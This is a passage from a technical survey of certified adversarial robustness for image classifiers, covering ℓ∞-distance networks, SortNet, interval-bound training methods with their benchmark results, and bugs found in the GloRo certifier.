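On inputs with a known range, an ℓ∞-distance neuron can carry out several simple operations. For two inputs between 0 and 1:

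- Weights (−10, 0) and bias −10 give x₁, because the first difference is at least 10 and always exceeds the second.
- Weights (10, 0) and bias −10 give −x₁.
- Weights (−10, −10) and bias −10 give the larger of x₁ and x₂.

Zhang and colleagues use these operations to prove that distance networks can approximate arbitrarily closely any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, on any bounded set of inputs. As in the proof for sorting networks, they build the target function f from simple pieces on a grid of points z. Each piece is a pyramid, f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞, which touches f at its peak and lies on or below f elsewhere. If every input is within ε/2 of a grid point, the highest pyramid at that input is at most ε below f.

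Each layer needs only two more neurons than the input has coordinates, which makes 3,074 for a CIFAR-10 image. All but two of these neurons copy the image to the next layer. One of the remaining two computes the pyramids one at a time, and the other stores the highest value so far.

However, the network constructed in the proof is impractically deep. With ε = 0.1 and the proof's grid spacing of ε/2, the number of pyramids for CIFAR-10 has about 4,000 digits. The theorem shows that the architecture does not rule out any 1-Lipschitz function, but it does not show that a network of practical size can classify images.

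### Certifying a whole training set

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, gives a construction that needs far fewer neurons. If any two training images from different classes are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞, a two-layer distance network can classify every training image correctly and certify it at radius r.

The first layer has one neuron for each training image, whose weights are the image's pixel values. Each neuron outputs the distance from the input to its training image. The second layer has one neuron for each class. Each neuron's weights are a large constant C for training images of its class and 0 for all others, and its bias is −C.

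To see what the second layer computes, suppose an input is 0.3 and 0.5 away from two training images of class A, and 0.4 away from one of class B. Let C = 2.

- For class A, the differences between distances and weights are 1.7, 1.5 and 0.4. The largest is 1.7, and subtracting 2 gives −0.3.
- For class B, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.6. The largest is 1.6, and subtracting 2 gives −0.4.

Each class's score is thus minus the distance from the input to the nearest training image of that class, so the network is a nearest-neighbour classifier. At a training image, the score of its own class is 0 and every other score is below −2r. The margin exceeds 2r, so the certified radius exceeds r.

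CIFAR-10 and MNIST both satisfy the condition at the usual test radii. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, r is 0.106 (27 brightness levels) for CIFAR-10, where the usual test radius is 8 levels, and 0.369 for MNIST, where the usual radius is 0.3. The network for CIFAR-10 would have 50,000 neurons in its first layer and about 154 million weights, not many more than the 121 million in the networks the group trained. Ordinary networks certified with interval bounds can fail to match this result even on three data points.

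This perfect score is no evidence of how well the network classifies test images, because the construction stores the training set and uses no relationship between what an image shows and its label. If all the training images were more than 2r apart, the network would certify every one of them at radius r even with randomly shuffled labels.

For a new image, the network returns the class of the nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance, which depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Two handwritten sevens, one shifted by a pixel, can be almost as far apart as a seven and a two. The nearest image in ℓ∞ is therefore likely to be an unreliable indicator of what a picture shows.

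For problems with two classes, the 2021 paper proves an upper bound on the error rate under attack on new data. The bound is the share of training images with small margins plus a term proportional to LW²/√n, for L layers of width W and n training images. With six layers of 5,120 neurons and 50,000 images, this term is about 700,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about networks of this size.

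### One coordinate at a time

If a distance network can certify all of CIFAR-10's training images, training may be partly why a trained one certifies only a third of the test images. Distance neurons are hard to train because their output depends on only one coordinate at a time, the one where the input and weight differ most. In the example with weights (0.2, 0.9), this is the second coordinate, so a small change to the first weight doesn't affect the output, and the gradient for that weight is zero.

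Near a given image, each class score in a deep network depends on one neuron in the layer below, which depends on one neuron in the layer below that, and so on down to a single pixel value. The score still changes at the maximum rate that a 1-Lipschitz network allows, but the gradient reaches only one weight per layer. In a six-layer network, a loss that compares two class scores therefore updates at most 12 weights per image, or at most 600,000 of the 121 million weights (0.5%) over an epoch of 50,000 images. The normalization described below spreads the gradient somewhat further. Zhang and colleagues observed updates to fewer than 1% of the parameters per epoch.

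### From ℓp to ℓ∞ during training

Their remedy is to train with ℓp distances,

‖x − w‖p = (∑ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

and gradually increase p. The ℓp distance approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows, but for finite p every coordinate contributes. The gradient for each weight is proportional to |xᵢ − wᵢ|^(p−1). With differences of 0.3 and 0.5, the first weight's gradient is 2.8% of the second's at p = 8. At p = 1000 it is smaller by a factor of about 10²²², which is zero for any practical purpose.

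On CIFAR-10, training starts with 100 epochs at p = 8. Over the next 650 epochs, p rises exponentially to 1000. The last 50 epochs use true ℓ∞ distances, which the certificate requires. The optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant. Most gradients become so small that the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ would outweigh this measure, so Zhang and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁰.

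Three standard training techniques also have to change:

- **Normalization.** A distance is never negative, so outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. With random starting weights and an input of all zeros, a neuron with 5,120 inputs outputs about 4. Batch normalization, the usual cure, subtracts each neuron's average output and divides by its standard deviation. The division would change the Lipschitz constant, so distance networks only subtract the average. After training, the average is a fixed number and acts as a bias.
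- **Initialization.** Deep distance networks with purely random starting weights fit even their training data worse than shallow ones. Zhang and colleagues set one weight in each neuron to −10, so that the neuron initially passes on a single input, as in the first of the operations above. With ten layers, this raised training accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%, but test accuracy only from 55.0% to 57.2%.
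- **Weight decay.** This technique shrinks the weights slightly at every step to limit overfitting. The usual form shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, which suits neurons that add up products. The version for distance networks follows the ℓp norm of the weights, so as p grows it acts almost entirely on the largest weight.

### Adding a conventional head

Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid, replacing the last distance layer with a small conventional network that had one hidden layer of 512 neurons.

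The distance layers are still 1-Lipschitz, but the head above them is not, so the margin formula no longer applies. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, none of the 5,120 features that enter the head changes by more than ε. Interval bounds can be used to propagate these ranges through the head's two layers and check that the correct class still has the highest score. The guarantee remains deterministic, but the certificate is more complicated and the training loss has to be based on the interval bounds.

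The same property allows distance networks to process features other than pixels. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses Lipschitz networks to certify classifiers that work on topological descriptions of data.

The table shows how the training techniques affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Distance network | With conventional head |
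|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distances from the start | 7.02% | 27.76% |
| ℓp relaxation | 32.56% | 29.71% |
| ℓp relaxation, new initialization | 32.71% | 35.02% |
| The same, with ordinary weight decay | 29.01% | 32.49% |
| The same, with ℓp weight decay | 33.30% | 35.42% |

The pure distance network's improvement comes almost entirely from the relaxation, while the hybrid's also depends on the new initialization. Bound propagation on conventional networks had already reached 33.38% certified accuracy, so the pure distance network only matched the best earlier result, while the hybrid beat it by two percentage points. However, the hybrid's conventional network on top lowered clean accuracy from 56.80% to 50.80%, and the distance architecture is less appealing if it needs that addition to do well.

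### How the relaxation undermined the loss

The relaxation that made training possible also caused a problem, which the group identified in its follow-up paper. A network of ℓp-distance neurons is not 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. If each of d inputs changes by t, the ℓp size of the change is d^(1/p) · t, and a neuron's output can change by that much. Over L layers of equal width, the constant can reach

d^(L/p).

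At p = 8, a layer with 5,120 inputs contributes a factor of 2.9. The bound for the whole six-layer network, whose first layer has 3,072 inputs, is 568. At p = 1000, the network's bound is 1.05.

The steep changes that the bound allows also occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues took trained networks, set p back to 8 and searched for steep changes in the scores near the test images. On average, the changes they found in the scores were more than 120 times as large as the changes in the input.

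The original training used a hinge loss,

max{θ − M, 0},

where M is the correct class's lead over its closest rival and is negative for misclassified images. Once the lead reaches the target θ, the loss is zero and the image no longer affects training. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a lead of just over 16/255, but the 2021 experiments used a target of 80/255.

A lead of 80/255 guarantees a radius of 40 brightness levels in a 1-Lipschitz network, but only 0.07 of a level when the Lipschitz constant is 568. Early in training, an image could therefore reach the target and stop contributing to the loss while still very close to the decision boundary. As p increased, the network could no longer produce such large leads, and the share of training images that met the target fell sharply and did not recover.

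When training ended, only 1.62% of the training images had a lead above the target. The share stayed below 2.5% even when training was extended to 4,000 epochs. The loss was therefore θ − M for nearly all images, and minimizing it meant maximizing the average lead, whatever the value of θ. Raising a badly misclassified image's lead from −0.5 to −0.4 reduced the loss as much as raising another's from 0 to 0.1, although only the second change produces a certificate at 8/255.

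Lowering the target made matters worse. Certified accuracy fell even on the training images when the target was 48/255 or less, because more images dropped out of the loss early on, while the Lipschitz constant was still large. By the time p was high enough for the certificate's assumption about leads to hold, the gradients were too sparse to correct the network.

### A loss that changes with p

The repair combines two losses and shifts the weight between them as p increases:

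λ · CE(s · F(x)) + min{max{1 − M/θ, 0}, 1}.

The first term is cross-entropy applied to the class scores F(x), with a learned parameter s that sets their scale. Cross-entropy has no cut-off, so it keeps widening the leads even when the Lipschitz constant is large. Like the temperature in the ℓ2 losses, s is used only during training.

The second term is a hinge loss capped at 1. With θ = 48/255, it is 0.75 for an image with a lead of 12/255 and 0 for one with a lead of 60/255. It is exactly 1 for every misclassified image, so those images contribute no gradient through this term. Late in training, when large corrections are no longer possible, the term concentrates on correctly classified images that could still gain a certificate.

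On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.0005 while p rises from 8 to 1000. λ is zero in the final epochs, when the network is exactly 1-Lipschitz. Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with simpler ones, tuning each separately.

| Loss | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with an offset | 53.37% | 34.91% |
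| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, constant λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Neither of the two basic losses does better than 33.3% alone, so most of the gain comes from combining them. Letting λ fall adds less than a point, but it makes training more reliable. With a constant λ of 0.005, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of five points between runs. With λ = 0 throughout, the network never did better than guessing (10%), because the clipped hinge loss cannot correct a misclassified image. With a falling λ, all 20 combinations of starting and final values that the researchers tried gave certified accuracy above 39%.

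The new networks also trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, but this made little difference. Networks trained with the new loss for 800 epochs still reached 39.61% certified accuracy. The architecture was unchanged, and the researchers left out the special weight decay, so nearly all of the improvement from 33.30% comes from the loss.

The best target was still 48/255, three times the 16/255 that the certificate requires. On the training images, a target close to 16/255 gave the best certified accuracy, which suggests that the extra margin helps with new images rather than with optimization.

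### Results across datasets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran several of the missing comparisons in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Hinge loss | With conventional head | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.66% / 97.73% | 98.86% / 97.60% | 98.93% / 97.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% / 92.64% | 98.56% / 93.09% | 98.56% / 93.20% |
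| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.33% / 50.94% | 65.62% / 51.05% | 60.61% / 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.80% / 33.30% | 50.80% / 35.42% | 54.30% / 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 55.05% / 19.28% | no result | 48.50% / 29.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | no result | 21.82% / 16.31% | 12.57% / 11.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the new loss increases certified accuracy by about 3, 7 and 10 points over the hinge loss as the radius grows. At 16/255, it also lowers clean accuracy by more than six points. On MNIST, there was little room for improvement. With the new loss, the pure distance network certifies more images than the hybrid on both datasets, so the conventional head is no longer necessary on either.

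The certificates prove nearly all of the network's robustness. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a 100-step gradient attack left 41.84% of test images correctly classified, and the certificates cover 40.06%. Gradient attacks may be weak against these networks, because each gradient is nonzero for so few pixels, but a stronger attack could only narrow the gap of 1.8 points. The distance network's low certified accuracy therefore comes from the network itself, since a better way of certifying it could add at most 1.8 points. For comparison, BRONet's ℓ2 certificates left a gap of 22 points at radius 108/255.

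Low clean accuracy is a more serious limitation. Even at the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, 2/255, the pure distance network misclassifies about 39% of unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1-Lipschitz limit across the whole input space helps little at such small radii, where conventional networks are easier to train and generalize better.

On TinyImageNet, a network trained with the new loss certified only 11.04% of images, although the researchers searched over the loss's main settings and trained for 1,000 epochs. They suspect that the loss does not suit datasets with many classes. However, the network that certified 16.31% had a conventional head as well as the old loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. A pure distance network trained with the old loss would have shown which of the two made the difference.

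### Training and certification time

Distance networks need about as much computation as ordinary networks of the same size, but use subtractions in place of multiplications. On one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, a training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 19.7 seconds with the hinge loss and 18.9 seconds with the new loss, so the original method's 800 epochs take about four and a half hours and the new method's 1,300 epochs take just under seven. An epoch on TinyImageNet took 55 seconds.

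Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 1.73 seconds, or about 0.17 milliseconds per image. The conventional head added almost nothing to this time.

All these networks are fully connected and don't use the arrangement of pixels in an image. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried convolutional distance layers in an eight-layer network with a conventional head. It took more than four times as much computation as the fully connected hybrid and certified 34.30% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, about one percentage point less. In their next design, SortNet, they changed the neuron instead, so that its output depends on more than the largest difference.

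## SortNet and its rivals from bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues designed SortNet after working out why distance networks do much better in the ℓ∞ norm than 1-Lipschitz networks with linear layers. Their explanation, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, is that linear layers cannot robustly compute simple logical functions such as OR.

### Why linear layers lose robustness

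The result covers what Zhang and colleagues call standard Lipschitz networks. In the linear layers of these networks, the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1. The activations are 1-Lipschitz and act on each value separately.

Suppose an input lists d features, each 0 or 1, and the correct class is "yes" if at least one feature is 1. Any two different inputs are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. A classifier achieves this radius if it scores "yes" as max(x) − 1/2 and "no" as 1/2 − max(x), because both scores are 1-Lipschitz and the margin is 1 for every input.

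A standard Lipschitz network falls far short of this when d is large. We can see why by comparing the all-zeros input with the d inputs that contain a single 1.

- Switching on feature i changes a first-layer value by the weight wᵢ. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the sizes of the d possible changes do too.
- The activation cannot enlarge any of these changes.
- A value in the next layer is a weighted sum of first-layer values, and its absolute weights also add up to at most 1. The sizes of its d possible changes therefore still add up to at most 1.

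The same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the class scores. Switching on one feature changes each score by at most 1/d on average over the d features, so the gap between the two scores changes by at most 2/d on average. That change must be at least the sum of the lead of "no" at the zero input and the lead of "yes" at the other input. At least one input therefore has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

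Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND, majority and parity. For each such function, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d). With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006, while the usual test radii are 0.1 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why such networks do badly on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white. The theorem does not prove this explanation, because recognizing a digit is a different task from computing the OR of its pixels.

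A second theorem concerns order statistics, meaning the largest of d numbers, the second largest and so on. Each is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. For d ≥ 2 and inputs between 0 and 1, every standard Lipschitz network misses a given order statistic by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

at some input. This is 0.25 for two inputs and 0.45 for ten. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.5, so in high dimensions the best network is hardly better than a constant.

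Making the network wider or deeper does not help, and neither does changing the activation. The absolute value function preserves gradients, but networks that use it have the same limit, so lost gradients cannot fully explain why these networks fail in ℓ∞. The theorems do not apply to ℓ2, or to networks whose Lipschitz constant is calculated more carefully than by multiplying the layers' constants.

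### MaxMin needs depth

MaxMin activations can compute the maximum of only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with log₂ d layers or fewer cannot approximate any order statistic, however wide it is. For 784 pixels, even ten layers are too few, and with four layers the error is at least 0.49. Earlier ℓ∞ experiments used at most four layers, which is consistent with the poor result of Anil and colleagues' network on MNIST.

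Some Boolean functions need a MaxMin network with depth proportional to d. The proof turns any MaxMin network that computes a Boolean function into a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but Claude Shannon showed that most functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates.

A distance network with only two layers can represent any Boolean function or order statistic. Each neuron can take the OR of any selection of inputs and negated inputs. Negating the first layer's outputs turns these ORs into ANDs, and the second layer takes the OR of those ANDs. Every Boolean function can be written in this form. But the first layer may have to be enormous, and the theorem does not show that training would find the right weights.

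### A neuron that uses every difference

A distance neuron uses only the largest order statistic. SortNet's neuron uses all of them:

y = w₁a₍₁₎ + w₂a₍₂₎ + … + w_d a₍d₎,

where a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest of the values |x₁ + b₁|, …, |x_d + b_d|, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value changes by more than ε, and neither does the weighted sum. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and the certified radius is again M/2.

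Setting w₁ = 1 and all other weights to 0 gives ‖x + b‖∞, an ℓ∞-distance neuron with weights −b. The general definition also allows other activations in place of the absolute value. With no activation, SortNet can reproduce sorting networks with groups of any size.

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training very slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights at

wₖ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1),

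where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that they choose before training. Each sorted value then counts ρ times as much as the one before it, and ρ = 0 gives the distance neuron.

With these weights, random dropping can replace sorting. Each coordinate is set to 0 with probability ρ, and the neuron outputs the largest remaining value. The k-th largest value becomes the output when it is kept and the k − 1 larger values are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). The expected output therefore equals the weighted sum.

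For example, suppose the two differences are 0.5 and 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325. With random dropping, the output is 0.5 half the time, 0.3 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so its average is also 0.325.

Training uses one random draw at a time, much like dropout, a common technique against overfitting. Dropping coordinates also lets the gradient reach ones other than the largest. A deterministic certificate requires the exact weighted sum, since random outputs would bring back sampling uncertainty.

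### SortNet's results

Zhang and colleagues also tried SortNet with a small conventional network on top, as they had with distance networks. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The last row is for ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Distance network | SortNet | SortNet with conventional head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.61% / 54.12% | 65.96% / 56.67% | 67.72% / 56.94% |
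| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.30% / 40.06% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 54.13% / 39.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 12.57% / 11.04% | no result | 25.69% / 18.18% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | no result | no result | 14.79% / 9.54% |

The improvement at 8/255 is only a third of a percentage point. At 2/255, SortNet without the head gains 2.6 points of certified accuracy and more than 5 points of clean accuracy.

SortNet trains quickly, taking 14.0 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia RTX 3090, compared with 18.9 for the distance network. On the reduced ImageNet, a smaller SortNet certified 9.02% of images and took 715 seconds per epoch, while the best earlier method certified 8.73% and took 16,269 seconds. The larger network in the table took about four days to train on two graphics cards.

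### Training ordinary networks on interval bounds

SortNet's main rivals are ordinary ReLU networks trained to be easy to certify. Nearly all of them rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods of this kind.

IBP starts with an interval for each pixel value and computes an interval for every value in the network. If a linear layer's inputs have interval centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of each interval. The prediction is certified if the correct class's lead over every other class has a positive lower bound. In training, the loss uses these lower bounds in place of the actual leads. The perturbation radius starts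 at 0 and grows over many epochs, because training is unstable otherwise.

The intervals can be much too wide, because they ignore how values depend on each other. Consider the network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which computes 1 − |x|. If x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 0.6, so IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, because the two outputs are never positive at the same time. The function stays positive up to a distance of 1 from zero, but IBP can prove this only for distances below 0.5.

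Training on interval bounds favours networks for which those bounds are tight, but it considerably reduces clean accuracy. Methods that compute tighter bounds have usually given worse results when used in training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother, more continuous loss that intervals produce.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

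Some of this looseness is unavoidable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. The network 1 − |x| classifies all three correctly and is robust at every radius below 1. They proved that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

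The proof is by contradiction. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would equal 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, IBP's output for some interval strictly between them includes that value. Here the value is 0, so IBP cannot prove that the network is positive on that interval.

The theorem concerns only certification right up to half the distance between the points. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range. A large enough network could therefore certify the three points at radius 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the usual test radius of eight brightness levels is far below half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. The theorem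 therefore does not rule out much better results at that radius, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy.

Their theorem for networks with a single hidden layer is stricter. If points spaced 2 apart alternate between two classes, IBP cannot certify nine or more of them at radius 0.5, or 25 or more at radius 0.1, for any such network. They also cite a result that two hidden layers are enough to avoid this limit.

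Neither theorem covers activations that both rise and fall, such as the absolute value in a distance neuron. The two-layer nearest-neighbour distance network certifies the three points at every radius below 1. In preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, replacing ReLU with such activations in ordinary networks did not make training or certification easier.

Certifying with more than intervals also gets around the limit. Branch-and-bound splits a problem that is too hard into smaller ones, usually by treating a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately, and bounds each one. For 1 − |x|, separating positive from negative inputs makes the interval bounds exact. The search continues until it proves robustness, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

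### Combining intervals with attacks

Because branch-and-bound can be used for certification, training no longer has to make plain interval bounds tight enough to certify a network on their own. Several methods therefore combine interval bounds with adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst inputs an attack can find.

- **SABR** runs an attack and propagates a small box around the result instead of the whole ball. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, the box had 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255.
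- **TAPS** uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and connects the two so that gradients pass through both. STAPS combines it with SABR.
- **MTL-IBP** adds the attack loss and the interval loss with weights 1 − α and α. De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255.

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, which has the same architecture as the student but trains only on attacks. The student learns to imitate the teacher's internal features while training on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. The teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.23% on CIFAR-10, but at 2/255 branch-and-bound certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tested, compared with 64.4% for the student.

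Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024), a common benchmark and software library, showed that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when older ones are tuned as carefully. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 tuning trials for each method and benchmark to find the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines intervals with linear bounds, rose from 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* to 76.33% and 60.94%.

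### Which family leads at each radius

The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues, Kaulen and colleagues, and De Palma, again with clean accuracy first. Rows marked "retuned" show the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for their networks. The ImageNet figures in those rows come from earlier work.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 |
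|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, best version | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% | 14.79% / 9.54% |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% | 15.96% / 6.13% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 30.63% / 22.31% | no result |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% | 20.33% / 12.39% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% | no result |
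| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 28.17% / 13.96% |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about five percentage points higher than any ReLU network's, with almost the same clean accuracy. At the smaller radii, ReLU networks lead on both measures. At 2/255, CC-Dist and MTL-IBP are effectively tied for certified accuracy, nearly eight points ahead of SortNet, and CC-Dist's clean accuracy is almost 14 points higher than SortNet's. Another SABR network from Kaulen and colleagues has slightly higher clean accuracy than CC-Dist, at 81.96%, and a certified accuracy of 64.11%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy and CC-Dist the highest clean accuracy.

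The datasets differ in pixel values and classes as well as radius, so radius alone does not explain the order of the methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% of images and SortNet 93.40%.

Progress for ReLU networks at 8/255 has almost stopped. IBP had already certified 34.97% in 2021, and CC-Dist certifies 35.52%. Better certification could hardly help, because in De Palma's repeated runs CC-Dist certified 35.05% on average and classified only 36.40% correctly under AutoAttack. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. Better certification could help more at 2/255, where the gap between certified and AutoAttack accuracy was about six points.

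The figures for ReLU networks are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They treat differences of up to half a point as too small to matter, since results vary by that much between training runs.

### What certification costs

SortNet certifies a prediction from the margin after a single forward pass. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 8 seconds, compared with 1.73 seconds for the distance network, presumably because evaluating SortNet exactly requires sorting. Plain interval bounds took about 4 seconds for a network trained with IBP.

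Branch-and-bound takes far longer. De Palma estimated the time for CC-Dist on one Nvidia RTX 8000, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certifying the test set would take about three hours, or 1.1 seconds per image. At 2/255 it would take 30 hours, six times as long as training both teacher and student. The 50,000 reduced ImageNet images would take two weeks. De Palma acknowledges that the search is too slow to run for each prediction in a real-time system.

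The lead of ReLU networks at 2/255 depends partly on this search. Branch-and-bound certified 63.24% of images for a published MTL-IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the network with the same settings and certified 50.09% using fast linear bounds alone, less than SortNet's 56.94%. The retrained network's clean accuracy, about 80%, was still much higher than SortNet's. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should concentrate on networks that need little computation to certify. In their comparisons, cutting the search limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

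### After SortNet

No successor to SortNet appears to have achieved better results. In February 2026, De Palma still described it as the best-performing 1-Lipschitz architecture for ℓ∞. The main improvement since 2022 has come from training data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated images and raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from 40.39% to 41.78%. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose from 9.2% to 17.28%.

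The network that certified 41.78% was trained without dropout; with dropout, it certified 41.32%. On the original data alone, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. "Dropout" here probably means SortNet's random dropping of coordinates. If so, the best version was in effect a distance network again, and the other order statistics helped mainly by limiting overfitting when data was scarce.

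Zhang and colleagues proposed learning the weights or ρ during training, and adding convolutions so the network could use the arrangement of pixels. De Palma suggests training 1-Lipschitz networks with a teacher, as in CC-Dist.

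## A certifier that gave false guarantees

A robustness guarantee is only reliable if the software that computes the certificates is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the method that LiResNet builds on. These flaws made the implementation certify predictions that were not robust.

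In one demonstration, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks, then rescaled some of its weights, which barely changed its outputs or its true Lipschitz constants. GloRo's software reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, almost equal to the network's clean accuracy of 98.45%. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Someone could have published this network as robust, and anyone who checked the claim with GloRo's software would have confirmed it.

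### What went wrong in the code

The rescaling worked because of a safeguard against division by zero. GloRo estimates each layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which normalises a vector to length 1 after each multiplication by the weights. The code did this by dividing by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. The added 10⁻⁹ is negligible at ordinary lengths, but small weights can make the vector shorter than 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimated Lipschitz constant is too small.

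The second flaw concerned ties. The code should have left out only the predicted class when computing the score of the "uncertified" class, but it left out every class that shared the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no class remained for comparison, and the software certified the prediction at any radius, even though the input lay exactly on a decision boundary.

The third flaw came from rounding. In a network with extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constants became exactly zero, which implies an unlimited radius.

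The flaws had little effect on networks that nobody had manipulated. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo in the normal way and checked them with their own verified certifier. GloRo's software overstated certified accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.22 on CIFAR-10.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even without these errors, power iteration is a poor basis for a certificate. Its estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one vector, and this factor cannot exceed the largest singular value. Stopping early therefore gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most, the estimate may never reach the correct value.

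Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, give a method that approaches the largest singular value of a matrix M from above. The method replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest increasingly dominates. After n steps, the method computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes its 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, so the result is an upper bound at every step.

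The table shows both methods for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9. Power iteration starts from a vector midway between the two directions.

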